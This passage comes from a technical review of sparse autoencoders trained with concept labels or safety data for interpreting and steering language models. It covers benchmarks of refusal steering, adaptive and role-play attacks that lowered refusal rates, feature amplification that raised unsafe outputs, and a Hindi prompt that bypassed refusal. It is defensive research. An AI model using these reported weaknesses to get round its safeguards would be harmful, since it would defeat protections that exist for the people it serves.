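Here f_i is the value of reserved feature i after a sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1 like its label. Each concept has its own cross-entropy term, so several concepts can be present at once. The SAE now reconstructs the residual stream instead of one MLP's output. The datasets cover toxicity, Shakespeare's style and 24 kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers. The personal information is labelled word by word.

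The paper also introduces the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). A monosemantic feature responds to a single concept and is the only feature that does. To compute the score, the researchers fit decision trees on the code and record these accuracies:

- a₀ is the accuracy of the best single feature.
- a_p is the accuracy of the best remaining feature after they delete the top p.
- c_i is the accuracy of a tree that may use more and more features as i grows from 1 to n, where it becomes nearly perfect.

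They combine them as follows:

local@p = 2(a₀ − a_p)

global = 1 − average of (c_i − a₀)

FMS@p = a₀ × (local@p + global) / 2

The local score is 1 if the best feature always predicts the concept correctly and the others do no better than chance. The global score is 1 if adding more features does not improve the prediction. A code with no information about the concept would have a₀ = 0.5, a local score of 0 and a global score of 1, so its FMS would be 0.25 instead of 0.

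| Concept | SAE | Best feature's accuracy | Global | Local@1 | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Unlabelled | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | G-SAE | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Shakespeare's style | Unlabelled | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Shakespeare's style | G-SAE | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Privacy, mean of 24 kinds | Unlabelled | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Privacy, mean of 24 kinds | G-SAE | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

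The reserved feature was the most informative for every concept. On average, the unlabelled SAE needed 41 features to match the reserved feature's accuracy. For usernames, phone numbers and IP addresses, it needed more than 750.

The local scores also show that G-SAE added a good feature for each concept without removing the concept from the other features. Half the local score is the accuracy lost by deleting the best feature. For toxicity this loss is 0.07, so the next-best feature still has an accuracy of 0.71. The next-best features for style and privacy have accuracies of about 0.72. All three are slightly better than the best features of the unlabelled SAEs. In the toxicity example, the next-best feature responds mainly to one swear word, while the reserved feature is active throughout the toxic sentences.

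The unlabelled SAEs were also weak baselines, because Härle and colleagues trained each one on a single small dataset. In an appendix, they tested a public SAE for Llama 3 8B that others had trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens. Its FMS@1 for toxicity was 0.42, higher than G-SAE's 0.37, although the two may not have used the same layer. Fine-tuning this SAE with the label loss raised its score to 0.49. Labels helped much less when the SAE was already good. Across the three datasets, the longest fine-tuning at the higher learning rate added 0.07 to 0.09 to the public SAE's scores, while labels added 0.11 to 0.34 to the scores of the SAEs trained from scratch.

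### AlignSAE

AlignSAE, which Yang and colleagues released in December 2025, tries to clear the concept out of the unreserved features, which they call free features. They compare its two training stages to the pretraining and post-training of a language model. In the first stage, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations for 100 epochs without labels. In the second, it trains for 500 epochs on the full loss:

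L = L_rec + 0.001 L_sparse + L_bind + 0.01 L_decorr + 0.5 L_value

Skipping the first stage left the free features highly correlated with one another. Yang and colleagues' measure of this redundancy rose from about 5 to 158.

The concepts here are relations, such as a person's university or employer. Each question asks about exactly one of them, so the binding loss treats the reserved features as competing answers:

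L_bind = CE(softmax(z_reserved), correct relation)

Softmax turns the reserved features' values into probabilities that add up to 1. With six reserved features, a value of 3 on the right one and 0 on the others gives a probability of 0.80, and a value of 6 gives 0.99. Training therefore keeps pushing the right feature upwards. In the detailed version of the loss, the sparsity penalty covers only the free features, so this growth adds no penalty. The exemption would also reverse the incentive in the example of insults and threats, because the penalty for an exempt toxicity feature plus an insult feature is 1λ, less than the 1.41λ for the combined feature.

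The decorrelation loss is

L_decorr = sum over reserved r and free j of cov(z_r, z_j)²

It is large when a free feature rises and falls together with a reserved one. A reserved feature's decoder column learns only from reconstruction, so if a free feature already supplies the direction t, the column does not learn it. The reserved feature could then detect its concept perfectly while its column was useless for steering. If the free feature stops supplying t, the reserved column has to learn it to keep reconstruction accurate.

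The value loss trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the value of the correct reserved feature alone. Yang and colleagues want the feature to carry information that helps answer the question. But the feature's value is a single number. To help distinguish between hundreds of universities, the university feature has to take different values for different answers, so its value no longer measures only whether the question is about a university.

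The AlignSAE paper tests its method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that the researchers had trained on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Each biography contains six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The SAE takes the activation at the last token of a question as input. It has six reserved features and 10,000 free ones.

At layer 6, the middle of the network, the correct reserved feature was the most active one for every question in a wording used in training. For two new wordings per relation, accuracy was 0.912. Guessing would give 0.167, and the SAE at layer 0 did no better than that on the new wordings. This fits the usual finding that early layers mostly represent individual words.

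Yang and colleagues also report that each concept occupies about one feature in AlignSAE and hundreds or thousands in an ordinary SAE. That measure weights features by the size of their values. Since the reserved features can grow without a penalty, they could dominate it even if many free features still carried traces of the concept. Another of their measures compares how much information the best and second-best features give about a concept. The gap averages 0.173 out of a maximum of 1 in AlignSAE and 0.000 in the ordinary SAE, so the labels clearly help but are far from isolating each concept perfectly.

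### The swap test

A reserved feature could follow its labels without having any effect on the model. To check for this, Yang and colleagues ask about one relation and steer towards another. If v_j is the decoder column for relation j, they change the activation to

x′ = x + α v_j

and let GPT-2 answer. For example, they ask where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and add the column for majors. The swap succeeds if GPT-2 answers "Dance", which is Stafford's major. The column is the same for all 1,000 people and contains nothing about Stafford, so GPT-2 has to retrieve that fact itself. This makes the test much stricter than checking whether the answer merely sounds like a major.

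At layer 6, about 54 per cent of swaps succeeded with a strength of α = 1, about 85 per cent with α = 2 and 23 per cent with α = 10. In about three quarters of the failures at α = 2, the model still gave the right kind of answer, such as the wrong city when the target was a city. Swaps to a birth city or a university made up 108 of the 154 failures, while swaps to a major failed only once.

The paper reports its best success rate as 0.847 in a table but as 94.8 per cent elsewhere in the text. The failure counts support the table. At α = 10, 766 failures made up 77 per cent of swaps, so the test must have included about 1,000 swaps. The 154 failures at α = 2 therefore give a success rate of about 85 per cent. No table in the paper supports the 94.8 per cent figure.

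Removing the binding loss reduced swap success to 0.053, and removing the decorrelation loss reduced it to 0.046. The first result is expected, since nothing ties a feature to its relation without the binding loss. The second is more informative because training still used the labels. It fits the explanation that a reserved feature's decoder column learns little if free features already encode the same relation.

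Swaps succeeded far less often when Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on harder questions, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", which combine two of 20 relations among 60 people. The reserved features still identified the relations perfectly, but at most 7.86 per cent of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary SAE, 1.5 to 2.7 per cent succeeded, about the same as naming one of the 60 people at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the computation for such questions over many tokens, so a change to one token at one layer can't redirect it.

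### Reading a concept and writing it

As detectors, reserved features are very close to ordinary probes. In SCAR, σ(h₀) is σ(w · x + b), where w is the reserved feature's row of the encoder. A linear probe on raw activations uses the same formula and the same cross-entropy loss on the labels. SCAR's reconstruction term also affects w, but it doesn't reward detection, so a reserved feature should detect its concept about as well as a linear probe, and no better.

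A probe lacks a decoder column. Yang and colleagues compared AlignSAE with a linear probe that classified the relation almost perfectly, but steering with the probe's direction swapped answers less reliably than AlignSAE did. This can happen if, for example, a concept adds (1, 1) to the activation and unrelated things make the second coordinate vary widely. A good probe mostly ignores the noisy coordinate and uses a direction close to (1, 0), but adding (1, 0) to an activation writes only half of the concept. An SAE has separate weights for reading and writing, and reconstruction trains the decoder column to write the whole of (1, 1).

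This is a good argument against steering with a probe's weights, but a simple alternative is to steer with the difference vector, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, this vector would also be (1, 1). Härle and colleagues included difference vectors in their steering tests on Llama 3 8B. Their success rate averages two scores, one for the intended change and one for language quality.

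| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespeare's style | Both at once | More privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Unlabelled SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE did best or tied for best in every column, and a language model that compared pairs of outputs also rated its text higher. But for toxicity it beat the difference vector by only 0.01, and with two concepts at once the two methods tied. The difference vectors used 20 to 192 examples, while G-SAE trained on whole datasets for 100 epochs.

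The advantage is largest for privacy, where G-SAE steers on many concepts at once and adjusts the strength of each direction according to how strongly the concept is already present. A difference vector has a constant strength, so this adjustment may explain part of the gain. Härle and colleagues also credit the adjustment for the toxicity result, but under their formula it does not apply when there is only one concept.

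### What the labels cost in reconstruction

If the label loss made the SAE reconstruct activations less accurately, its free features would become less useful for everything else. AlignSAE's published errors don't show whether this happens. The mean squared error is 0.000065 at layer 0 and 0.074 at layer 6, and Yang and colleagues describe the difference as a trade-off for a clean structure. But both SAEs were trained with the same label losses, and raw squared errors are hard to compare across layers. Measuring the effect of the labels would require the layer 6 error for the same SAE trained without them, which the paper doesn't report.

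The appendices on G-SAE include this comparison, which uses SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The benchmark's prediction score is 1 when the language model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation.

| Training | Data | Squared error without → with labels | Prediction score without → with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Toxicity | 0.328 → 0.407 | 0.814 → 0.810 |
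| From scratch | Shakespeare's style | 0.351 → 0.350 | 0.604 → 0.692 |
| From scratch | Privacy | 0.131 → 0.264 | 0.572 → 0.688 |
| Fine-tuning a public SAE | Toxicity | 0.002 → 0.003 | 0.991 → 0.976 |
| Fine-tuning a public SAE | Shakespeare's style | 0.002 → 0.003 | 0.991 → 0.977 |
| Fine-tuning a public SAE | Privacy | 0.002 → 0.008 | 0.991 → 0.897 |

For SAEs trained from scratch, adding labels doubled the squared error on the privacy data, raised it by a quarter on toxicity and left it unchanged on style. The prediction score stayed the same or improved. But scores between 0.57 and 0.81 are poor anyway, so the labels had little good reconstruction to damage.

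The public SAE is a better test. Its prediction score fell by about 0.015 with one reserved feature. With the 24 privacy concepts, its shortfall from a perfect score grew more than tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.103. With a quarter of the training, the damage was about half as large and most of the gain in FMS remained. Härle and colleagues describe the fine-tuned SAEs as comparable to the original, which is fair for toxicity and style but not for privacy.

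The main text also compares "pretraining" and "finetuning" as two ways to apply G-SAE. The pretraining figures are identical to those for the unlabelled public SAE in the appendix, so the comparison is between the SAE before and after training on labels.

### Reserved features for images

Work on images gives a more direct test of whether unlabelled SAEs miss the concepts people want. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An automatic tool gave each feature the best-fitting name from a list of concepts. On two lists related to the SAE's training images, 27 and 45 per cent of the concepts were not chosen for any feature. These figures may overstate how many concepts the SAE misses, because each feature can have only one name. If "dog"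 fits a feature slightly better than "canine", "canine" can count as missing.

They deleted more than half the features, those that were hard to interpret and poor for steering, and added about 2,000 reserved features for missing concepts. A second CLIP model supplied the labels. Unlike AlignSAE, their method also applies a label loss to the decoder. It runs each reconstruction back through the encoder for the reserved features and trains their decoder columns so that the encoder recovers the labelled concepts.

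When CLIP classified images from the SAE's reconstructions, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.07 to 73.78 per cent. The average steering score rose from 0.198 to 0.261, but this improvement came from deleting bad features rather than from the labels, since the reserved features scored 0.231 and the surviving unlabelled ones 0.263. The labels helped more with interpretability, where the reserved features scored 0.323 and the surviving unlabelled ones 0.238.

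In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the labelled part before the free part. Their labels mark where a concept appears in an image as well as whether it does, which avoids SCAR's crude labelling of whole prompts. They tested the method with facial concepts on photographs of people. The labelled part alone rebuilt the face better than the background, where its error was about 1.4 times as large. A rival method trained only on whether each concept was present rebuilt both about equally well.

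All of these methods need somebody to choose the concepts. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate list by tying the SAE's directions to the words and word pieces in the language model's vocabulary. This seems better suited to concepts that have their own word than to concepts such as attempting to deceive the user.

### Scale, data and choice of concepts

The most convincing evidence that a reserved feature controls a model comes from the swap test, which used a very small GPT-2 trained on facts about invented people. Even the new question wordings came from fixed templates. Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more varied questions, but left them out of the main tests because GPT-2 couldn't reliably answer many of them. Their largest experiment covers 91 relations from a public database of facts. The right reserved feature was the most active one for 98.7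 per cent of training questions and 75.7 per cent of questions with new wordings or people. They report no swaps for this experiment, so nobody knows whether reserved features still control the model with that many relations.

Tests of G-SAE on larger models used less demanding measures. Steering reduced toxicity by 86 per cent in Llama 3 70B and by 91 per cent in the 8B version. Grammar and spelling worsened by about 12 per cent in the 70B model and 1 per cent in the 8B model.

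Few of these concepts resemble the harder cases in AI safety. A relation between a person and a city has a definite right answer, and each question in AlignSAE's data involves a known relation at a known step. Harmful intent is vaguer, and a prompt can be harmful in several ways at once. AlignSAE's softmax can't represent this overlap without changes, though G-SAE's separate losses can. Toxicity is the closest of G-SAE's concepts to a typical safety label, and it had the lowest accuracy and the weakest isolation. Härle and colleagues suggest splitting it into narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity, which would require more labels.

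Reserved features also make it harder to add a concept later, since each new concept means training the SAE again. Fine-tuning the public SAE took only a few million tokens, compared with 8.5 billion for the original training, so it takes little compute. But fine-tuning can alter every feature, so anyone who relies on existing probes or feature names would have to check them again.

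## The case for training the whole autoencoder towards safety

Reserved features suit sharply defined concepts better than harmful intent. A model's refusal may depend on a prompt's topic, its purpose and the person it targets. If the activations represent safety through many directions, reserving one feature for it leaves the rest of the dictionary (the SAE's full set of decoder directions) shaped only by reconstruction training. Some researchers therefore try to shape every feature by adding safety terms to the loss or choosing training data about dangerous subjects.

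Yeon and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. They cite work in which a cone of directions controls refusal, although they also cite Arditi and co-workers, who traced refusal to a single direction. In their own experiments, none of the reference directions they tested cleanly separated the activations of safe and unsafe prompts. But they chose those directions without using labels. If harm slightly raises activations along two of the directions, each may separate the groups poorly on its own while their sum separates them well.

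Their steering results support the argument better. They score a system by the percentage of harmful requests it refuses minus the percentage of harmless ones it refuses. On validation prompts, steering with the single best direction scored 55.4, and steering with about 5,200 directions scored 90.1. The single direction acted at one layer and the larger set acted at four, so the extra layers may explain part of the gap.

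Even if safety involves many directions, training the SAE on safety labels may be unnecessary, because a feature probe with a thousand weights can already combine a thousand weak signals from a fixed SAE. The case for training on labels is stronger for steering, which adds the decoder directions to the activations. If each direction represents only part of refusal, mixed with something else, adding many of them also adds a lot that is unrelated to refusal.

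### GSAE's loss

Yeon and colleagues call their method GSAE, for graph-regularised sparse autoencoder. They released it in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They train a separate SAE with 65,536 features at each of four middle layers of Llama 3 8B, using activations averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. The loss is

L = ||x − x̂||² + 0.0001 ||z||₁ + 0.02 L_cls + 0.001 × sum over features j of d_jᵀ G d_j

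The first three terms are the reconstruction error, the sparsity penalty and the label loss from the jointly trained harmfulness probe. In the last term, d_j is the decoder direction of feature j, and the matrix G comes from a graph of the activation's coordinates.

To build the graph, they record the value of each of the 4,096 coordinates on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. They connect two coordinates if the cosine similarity between their lists of 10,000 values is at least 0.6, and use that similarity as the weight A_uv of the connection. For one decoder direction d, the penalty is then

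dᵀ G d = sum over connected pairs (u, v) of A_uv (d_u/√deg_u − d_v/√deg_v)²

where deg_u is the total weight of the connections at coordinate u. Suppose two coordinates have a connection to each other and to nothing else. A direction of length 1 that gives them equal weights has a penalty of 0. A direction that uses only one of them has a penalty of 1, and a direction that gives them equal and opposite weights has a penalty of 2. Training therefore favours directions that treat co-active coordinates alike.

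Unlike the label loss, this penalty acts directly on the decoder, so it changes the vectors the researchers later use for steering. At the layer they plot, the median penalty for directions of length 1 fell from about 0.185 to 0.030. This confirms that the directions became smoother, but the formula has no term for safety. Coordinates could also rise and fall together because of a prompt's topic, which is why Yeon and colleagues included harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

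They then give each direction three scores:

- its smoothness on the graph
- the size of the weight that the harmfulness probe gives its feature
- how much steering with it alone reduces harmful answers, minus the needless refusals it causes.

They take the geometric mean of these scores, so a direction that scores badly on any one of them drops out. They keep about 5,200 directions, or about 2 per cent of the total across the four layers.

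While the system runs, a random forest estimates the risk from the SAE codes. If a prompt's risk is at least 0.65, the system sends a fixed refusal instead of generating an answer. If the risk is below 0.30, the model answers as usual. In between, the random forest checks each new token and turns steering on when the risk stays high and off when it falls.

### What the graph added

The main test used the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no safety training, and JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

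| System | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.6 | 10.8 | −8.2 |
| SAE with linear probe | 44.9 | 8.1 | 36.8 |
| Full pipeline without the graph | 67.8 | 9.0 | 58.8 |
| GSAE without the risk gates | 73.1 | 11.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama Guard on inputs and outputs | 76.6 | 7.0 | 69.6 |
| GSAE | 84.6 | 5.7 | 78.9 |

GSAE scored 9 points higher than Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and ran almost four times as fast. Adding the graph to the full pipeline improved the score by 20.1 points, mostly because the model refused more harmful requests. That test had only a hundred harmful requests, but the graph also added 16.8 points on HarmBench and 18.8 on XSTest, two other safety benchmarks. On general knowledge and arithmetic tests, GSAE lost an average of 4.2 points compared with the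 unsteered model. The pipeline without the graph lost 3.6, so the graph accounted for only 0.6 points of the loss.

These scores measure detection as well as steering, because the fixed refusal counts as a refusal. In one test, the risk estimates for harmful prompts clustered near 1, far above the cut-off of 0.65, so the fixed refusal probably accounts for many of the refusals. GSAE still refused 73.1 per cent of harmful requests with the gates removed, so steering works by itself. But the random forest uses the codes of whichever SAE it is paired with, and the graph may have improved those codes too. The 20.1 points therefore can't all be credited to better steering directions.

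The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because two appendix tables give different scores for the method without the graph on the validation prompts, 53.6 in one and 72.5 in the other. GSAE scores 90.1 in both, so the graph added either 36.5 points or 17.6. The scores may differ because the "identity" graph in the table with the lower score replaced G with the identity matrix, which would penalise long decoder directions instead of removing the penalty.

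The training set seems to have been tiny. The listed settings are batches of 16 and at most 500 iterations, or about 8,000 activations per layer if one iteration is one batch. Each SAE has eight times as many features as training activations, so many decoder directions may have stayed close to their random starting values. A penalty that pulls them towards common patterns of activity could help a lot here, but much less in an SAE trained on billions of tokens. Härle and colleagues saw a similar effect with reserved features, where labels helped less when the SAE was already good.

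GSAE still refused 71 to 88 per cent of the time when attackers could query the system but not inspect the steering. Attackers with full access to the directions and thresholds reduced this to 51.9 per cent. GSAE also failed to refuse some harmful requests that were framed indirectly, such as one asking the model to play a corrupt accountant in a novel and explain how to launder money. Yeon and colleagues suggest that the graph, which they built mainly from direct requests, may not represent such prompts well. GSAE also refused a harmless request to describe the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

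### The missing test of the labels

These results don't show whether GSAE needed the label loss, because every SAE in the table was trained with it, including those in the two baselines. Yeon and colleagues take the 36.8 for the SAE with a linear probe as confirmation that supervision alone is insufficient. But the difference between that and the full pipeline's 58.8 comes from how a label-trained SAE is used. The baseline refuses whatever the probe flags, while the full pipeline adds the steering directions and the gates.

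The appendix lists three tested values for the label weight: 0.001, 0.02 and 0.05. Zero isn't among them, and the label weight has no table of results, though other settings do. A direct test would set the label weight to zero, fit the harmfulness probe after training the SAE, and leave the graph, the selection of directions and the gates unchanged. If the score stayed near 78.9, the labels would be useful for choosing directions but unnecessary for learning them.

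*MetaSAEs* (2026) includes this kind of control for a different penalty, which discourages features that combinations of other features could reproduce. With the penalty's weight set to zero, joint training did not systematically reduce how often features were active together, so the improvement came from the penalty itself. The penalty also raised reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent.

One of GSAE's appendix tests addresses the question more directly, although it concerns how to choose directions after training. Ranking them by the probe's weights alone gave a validation score of 72.8, and ranking them by smoothness alone gave 68.5. Labels were only slightly more useful than smoothness for this purpose. But both rankings used an SAE trained with labels, so the test doesn't show how an SAE trained without them would do.

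*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* compares its method, ClassifSAE, with an ordinary TopK SAE. ClassifSAE trains a classifier on part of the SAE's code to predict the language model's own decisions, right or wrong, so the features are shaped by what the model does rather than what people think it should do. Across seven language models and four classification datasets, ClassifSAE's features were easier to interpret and had more influence on the models' decisions than the TopK SAE's. ClassifSAE also limits how often each feature can be active, which may explain some of the improvement.

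### ClasSAE and shuffled labels

The clearest measurement of how labels affect a whole dictionary comes from work on images. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE with 16,384 features on CLIP's representations of photographs from 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. During training, the SAE also learns a table M that assigns features to classes. An entry M_ic near 1 means that feature i is assigned to class c.

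For each image, the score of class c is the share of active features that have claimed it:

s_c = (1/k) × sum over features i of p_i M_ic

Here k is the number of active features, and p_i is close to 1 for an active feature and close to 0 for an inactive one. If a photograph of a Siamese cat activates 380 features and 285 of them are assigned to that breed, the breed's score is 0.75. The label loss increases the score of the correct class relative to the others. Without a limit, every feature could be assigned to every class, so the method allows an average of 40 classes per feature.

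The numbers p_i come from a smooth version of ranking features by size, so the label gradient can reach features just below the cutoff as well as those above it. Stępień and colleagues also train a control on randomly shuffled labels, which keeps the whole mechanism but removes the information in the labels.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification accuracy | Editing score, 20 features | 200 features | 600 features |
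|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no labels | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| Standard, no labels | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.001 | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |
| ClasSAE | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE L¹ | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.011 | 0.394 | 0.474 |

BatchTopK is a TopK SAE that shares its quota of active features across a batch of images, and ClasSAE selects its active features the same way. ClasSAE Hard uses BatchTopK's usual training gradient for reconstruction, and the L¹ version uses a sparsity penalty like the standard SAE's.

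Real labels reduced the variance explained from 0.973 to 0.934, so the unexplained part rose from 2.7 to 6.6 per cent, nearly two and a half times as much. With shuffled labels, the SAE reconstructed slightly better than BatchTopK, so the loss comes from making features follow the classes and not from the extra machinery itself. Shuffled labels probably did no harm because they give the encoder nothing consistent to learn, so their gradients mostly cancel out.

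For classification, each SAE predicted the class with the highest score. The unlabelled SAEs had no learned table, so Stępień and colleagues made one afterwards from how often each feature was active for each class. With such a table, the standard SAE had an accuracy of 0.760, compared with 0.750 for the main version of ClasSAE. The best label-trained version, which used L¹, reached 0.799, about four percentage points above the standard SAE, but it also had more active features per image (444 compared with 346).

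BatchTopK's accuracy of 0.002 is about chance, yet it explains more than 97 per cent of the variance. The remaining variance is unlikely to contain all the information about the classes. The low accuracy more likely comes from the scoring rule, which counts active features and ignores their strengths. A linear probe fitted on each code would have been a fairer test, but Stępień and colleagues didn't include one in this comparison. The results show that training with labels makes a simple scoring rule work, but they don't show that it adds information a probe couldn't have found.

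The editing test removes the features most closely tied to a class and measures whether a probe for that class fails while probes for other classes are unaffected. The label-trained SAEs did far worse than the unlabelled ones when 20 features were removed, but better when 600 were. Stępień and colleagues attribute this to ClasSAE using more features to represent each class. Reserved features, by contrast, are meant to concentrate a concept in one place. With each SAE at the best of its three settings, ClasSAE Hard scores 0.517 and the standard SAE 0.465, so the labels help somewhat, but the edits involve hundreds of features.

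ImageNet classes are also much more clear-cut than safety labels, because every photograph has a single class and most classes are concrete objects. The experiment used image representations, so it doesn't measure how much reconstruction quality a language model's SAE would lose if it were trained with harmfulness labels.

### Changing the training data

Researchers can also keep the same loss and train the SAE on more text about the subject they care about, without labeling individual prompts. The extra text makes the subject's rarer concepts more common in the training data, so representing them reduces the loss by more. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* does the opposite, training only on safe prompts.

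Researchers add such text in several ways. Bricken and colleagues mixed extra biology text into the general training data. Others fine-tune an existing SAE, as Google DeepMind did with chat data, or train one from scratch on text about the chosen subject.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B, a small open model. For training data, they searched a large web corpus for text similar to about 9,200 tokens from physics papers, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same SAE on the general corpus. With equal numbers of active features, replacing Gemma's activations with the specialised SAE's reconstructions damaged Gemma's predictions on physics text less than using the comparison SAE's. The specialised SAE also had features for more of the rare physics terms. They got similar results for toxic text.

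This generalised better when the search was by meaning rather than by keywords, especially to physics questions written in a different format from the papers. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on the papers but made them worse on the questions, which suggests that the SAE was learning the format of the papers as well as their content.

Even within a subject, ordinary training gives most weight to common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

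L_t = (1/t) log(average of exp(t × loss on each example))

If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their average is 2, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is about 2.86 because it gives much more weight to the example with the worse reconstruction. Specialised SAEs trained on the tilted loss had features that were easier to explain than those of the general baseline. Those trained on the ordinary loss reconstructed physics text better, but their features were no easier to explain than the baseline's.

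Muhamed and colleagues' most practical test used short biographies of professors and nurses. The classifier learned to predict profession from examples in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed the SAE features most responsible for this and measured accuracy on whichever of the four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses) the classifier handled worst.

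| SAE | Worst-group accuracy after removing features (%) | After also retraining the classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to an eighth of its features | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of its features | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The specialised SAE gained 12.5 points, but retraining the classifier reduced its advantage to half a point. It kept a large advantage when the researchers deleted seven eighths of the features before fine-tuning. That comparison is biased towards the specialised SAE, because fine-tuning helped it recover from the deletion, while the general SAE had no further training. Fine-tuning on general text might have helped the general SAE partly recover too.

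*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that an SAE needs much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible features. A specialised SAE trained on a small dataset could therefore reconstruct activations from its subject well even though many of its features would change in another training run. This concern is greater for GSAE if it really did learn from about 8,000 activations per layer.

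### Safe-SAIL

The largest safety dictionary of this kind comes from *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by researchers at Alibaba. The team trained SAEs with about 20,000 features each for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using questions and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. They used no labels in the training loss.

To find features that respond to a concept, they made 10,000 pairs of prompts, with the concept present in one and removed from the other. In one pair, for instance, a description of a shooting game changes from "terrorist organizations" to "enemy forces". For each feature, they calculated

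freq = (pairs in which the feature is active only on the original prompt) / (all pairs)

They then counted the features with a freq above 0.25 in SAEs with different numbers of active features per token. There were 130 with 20 active, 406 with 200 and only 25 with 1,000, even though reconstruction kept improving as more features were active. With 2,000 active features, nearly as many as the activation has dimensions, reconstruction was almost perfect, but only three features had a freq above 0.25. So choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have been a bad way to find safety features.

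Weng and colleagues used the SAEs with 200 active features to collect 1,758 safety-related features from five layers, and had a language model explain each one. Another model then checked each explanation by using it to predict where the feature would be active. For the best explainer, these predictions had an average correlation of about 0.33 with the feature's real activity, so the explanations are only rough guides.

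Weng and colleagues don't compare these results with an SAE trained on general text. Their tests vary the number of active features and the part of the layer that the SAE copies, but always use the safety data. A general SAE for the same model might have had 300 or 3,000 features that passed the same tests. Weng and colleagues also kept the training data private, so others can't train a matching pair of SAEs on it. The 1,758 features are useful for studying this model, but they don't show that safety data produced a better dictionary.

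Some of the features do affect behaviour. Amplifying one pornography feature increased the share of unsafe responses from 22 to 74 per cent, but it also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 49.8 to 27.9 per cent, which is close to what guessing would achieve. Amplifying a profanity feature increased the share of unsafe responses in English from 0 to 97.8 per cent and lowered the MMLU score less, to 38.0 per cent.

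The dictionary can also suggest why a safeguard fails. Qwen refused an English prompt related to child sexual abuse but didn't refuse one in Hindi. On the English prompt, features for individual words in the early layers led to features for exploitation in later ones. On the Hindi prompt, the later features were weak or absent, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the model didn't understand the concepts in Hindi. The unsafe answer fits that explanation, but if the SAEs were trained on little Hindi, they could have missed concepts that the model did represent. A general multilingual SAE would help distinguish these explanations.

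Weng and colleagues want to extend the dictionary to privacy leaks, self-replication and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Data will be harder to collect for deceptive alignment than for pornography or violence, because a deceptive answer can look exactly like an honest one.

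## The case for probing raw activations instead

Researchers already have thousands of labelled harmful requests, spam messages and toxic posts, though labelled examples of deception may be hard to collect. Where labels are plentiful, some researchers see no need for an SAE in the detector. A raw-activation probe needs only the labels and the activations that the model computes anyway, and in the largest comparisons so far it has usually been at least as accurate as a probe on SAE features. They therefore treat the raw-activation probe as the baseline that feature probes and label-trained SAEs must beat, and reserve SAEs for explaining results and for exploration. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend supervised methods for clearly defined concepts chosen in advance and SAEs for exploratory analysis.

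Probing raw activations saves compute mainly in training, because it doesn't require training an SAE on billions of tokens for each new model and layer. Running the probe accounts for little of the saving. On Llama 3.1 8B, a raw-activation probe takes 4,096 multiplications per token. A probe on 16 features of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE needs only those features' rows of the encoder, so it takes about 16 times as many multiplications, which is still negligible compared with running the model. A TopK SAE takes more, over 500 million multiplications for 131,072 features, because finding the k largest features requires computing all of them.

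### A test on 113 datasets

The broadest evidence comes from researchers who at first viewed SAEs more favourably. In an early post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that feature probes beat the baselines in 27 per cent of their comparisons, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They called feature probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. Kantamneni and colleagues withdrew that recommendation in the full paper, after adding datasets, changing the test and strengthening the baselines.

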